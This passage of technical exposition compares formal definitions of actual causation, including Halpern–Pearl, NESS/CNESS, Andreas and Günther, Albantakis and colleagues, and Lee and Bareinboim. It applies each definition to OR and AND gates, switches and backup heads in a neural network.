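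*What Caused What?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) gives a quantitative account based on integrated information theory, originally a theory of consciousness. It treats all input states as equally likely and measures how much the outcome raises the probability of a candidate cause. In a two-head OR, the answer is on in three of the four input states, and A1 is on in two of those three. The answer being on therefore raises the probability that A1 was on from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. The result for A2 is the same.

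In this account, an outcome can have only one actual cause, although that cause can be a group. The cause of "Rome" is therefore one of the two heads, but which one is undetermined. The pair scores 0.415 bits, the same as each head, but a minimality rule excludes it. In an AND gate, knowing the outcome raises the probability that both heads were on from 1/4 to 1, which is 2 bits, so the pair is the cause. Albantakis and colleagues also calculate effects, and in the OR gate, the answer is the effect of each head.

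| Definition | Causes in a two-head OR | Causes in a two-head AND |
|---|---|---|
| Original and updated Halpern–Pearl | Each head | Each head |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | Only the pair | Each head |
| NESS and CNESS | Each head | Each head |
| Andreas and Günther | Each head, and the pair | Each head, and the pair |
| Albantakis and colleagues | One head, undetermined which | Only the pair |

The modified Halpern–Pearl definition identifies the smallest sets of components that could have prevented the outcome, while Albantakis and colleagues' definition identifies sets that were just enough to produce it. For example, if all four heads are on and three are needed, any two heads are a cause under the modified definition, but the cause under Albantakis and colleagues' definition is some set of three. Their definition also weights input states equally, which is a drawback for redundant heads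 that copy the same input, because half of the included states never occur.

### Are switches causes?

Critics of Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation object that a switch shouldn't count as a cause if it only decides which track a train takes. For a head S that switches between two later heads, the equations are C1 = S, C2 = NOT S, and y = C1 OR C2. The model gives the same answer whatever S does, but S counts as a cause because the definition lets the researcher freeze C2 at 0, and y then depends on S.

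Andreas and Günther argue that Halpern and Pearl can't easily avoid this. Halpern and Pearl's definition credits a primary head that has a backup by freezing a silent component, and it credits the switch in the same way. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, show that CNESS has the same problem, because S's path through C1 doesn't produce the answer when S is off. An earlier definition by Beckers and Vennekens doesn't count the switch as a cause, but it also doesn't count Suzy's throw as a cause of the bottle breaking.

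Halpern and Pearl reply that the two routes could fail separately. Halpern has also used his ranking of normal and abnormal situations to exclude the switch as a cause. In a network, the rule that allows only naturally occurring combinations of activations could have the same effect. If each prompt turns on exactly one of C1 and C2, the setting with both off never occurs, so the rule excludes it. The frozen setting in the backup network does occur on some prompts, so the rule allows it and P remains a cause.

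Andreas and Günther's own account doesn't count the switch as a cause, because the equations guarantee the outcome even without any information about what happened. No model leaves the outcome open, so nothing can count as bringing it about. Some philosophers reply that real switches also depend on other conditions, such as a clear track, so the outcome isn't guaranteed. Andreas and Günther therefore also require that the absence of a cause not be able to bring about the same outcome. This still excludes the switch, since the train can arrive with the switch in either position.

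Lee and Bareinboim instead let the contingency change only variables that don't respond to the candidate cause. C1 and C2 both respond to S, so neither can be part of the contingency and S is not a cause. In the two-head OR, A2 doesn't respond to A1, so the researcher may switch A2 off, and A1 is a cause.

Under this restriction, whether a primary head P with a backup B counts as a cause depends on which variables the causal model includes. If it includes only P and B, then B responds to P, so the researcher can't freeze B and P is not a cause. If it also includes the backup's early stage R, which doesn't respond to P, the researcher can switch R off, and P is a cause. This matches the earlier calculation that didn't allow freezing B, which gave P a responsibility of 0 in the first case and 1/2 in the second.

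Lee and Bareinboim see this as a modelling question, because without R, the backup circuit and the switch both reduce to the same equation, y = P OR NOT P. For a trained network, the question is partly empirical, because a researcher can look for an earlier component that feeds the backup and test whether that component stays the same when P is removed.
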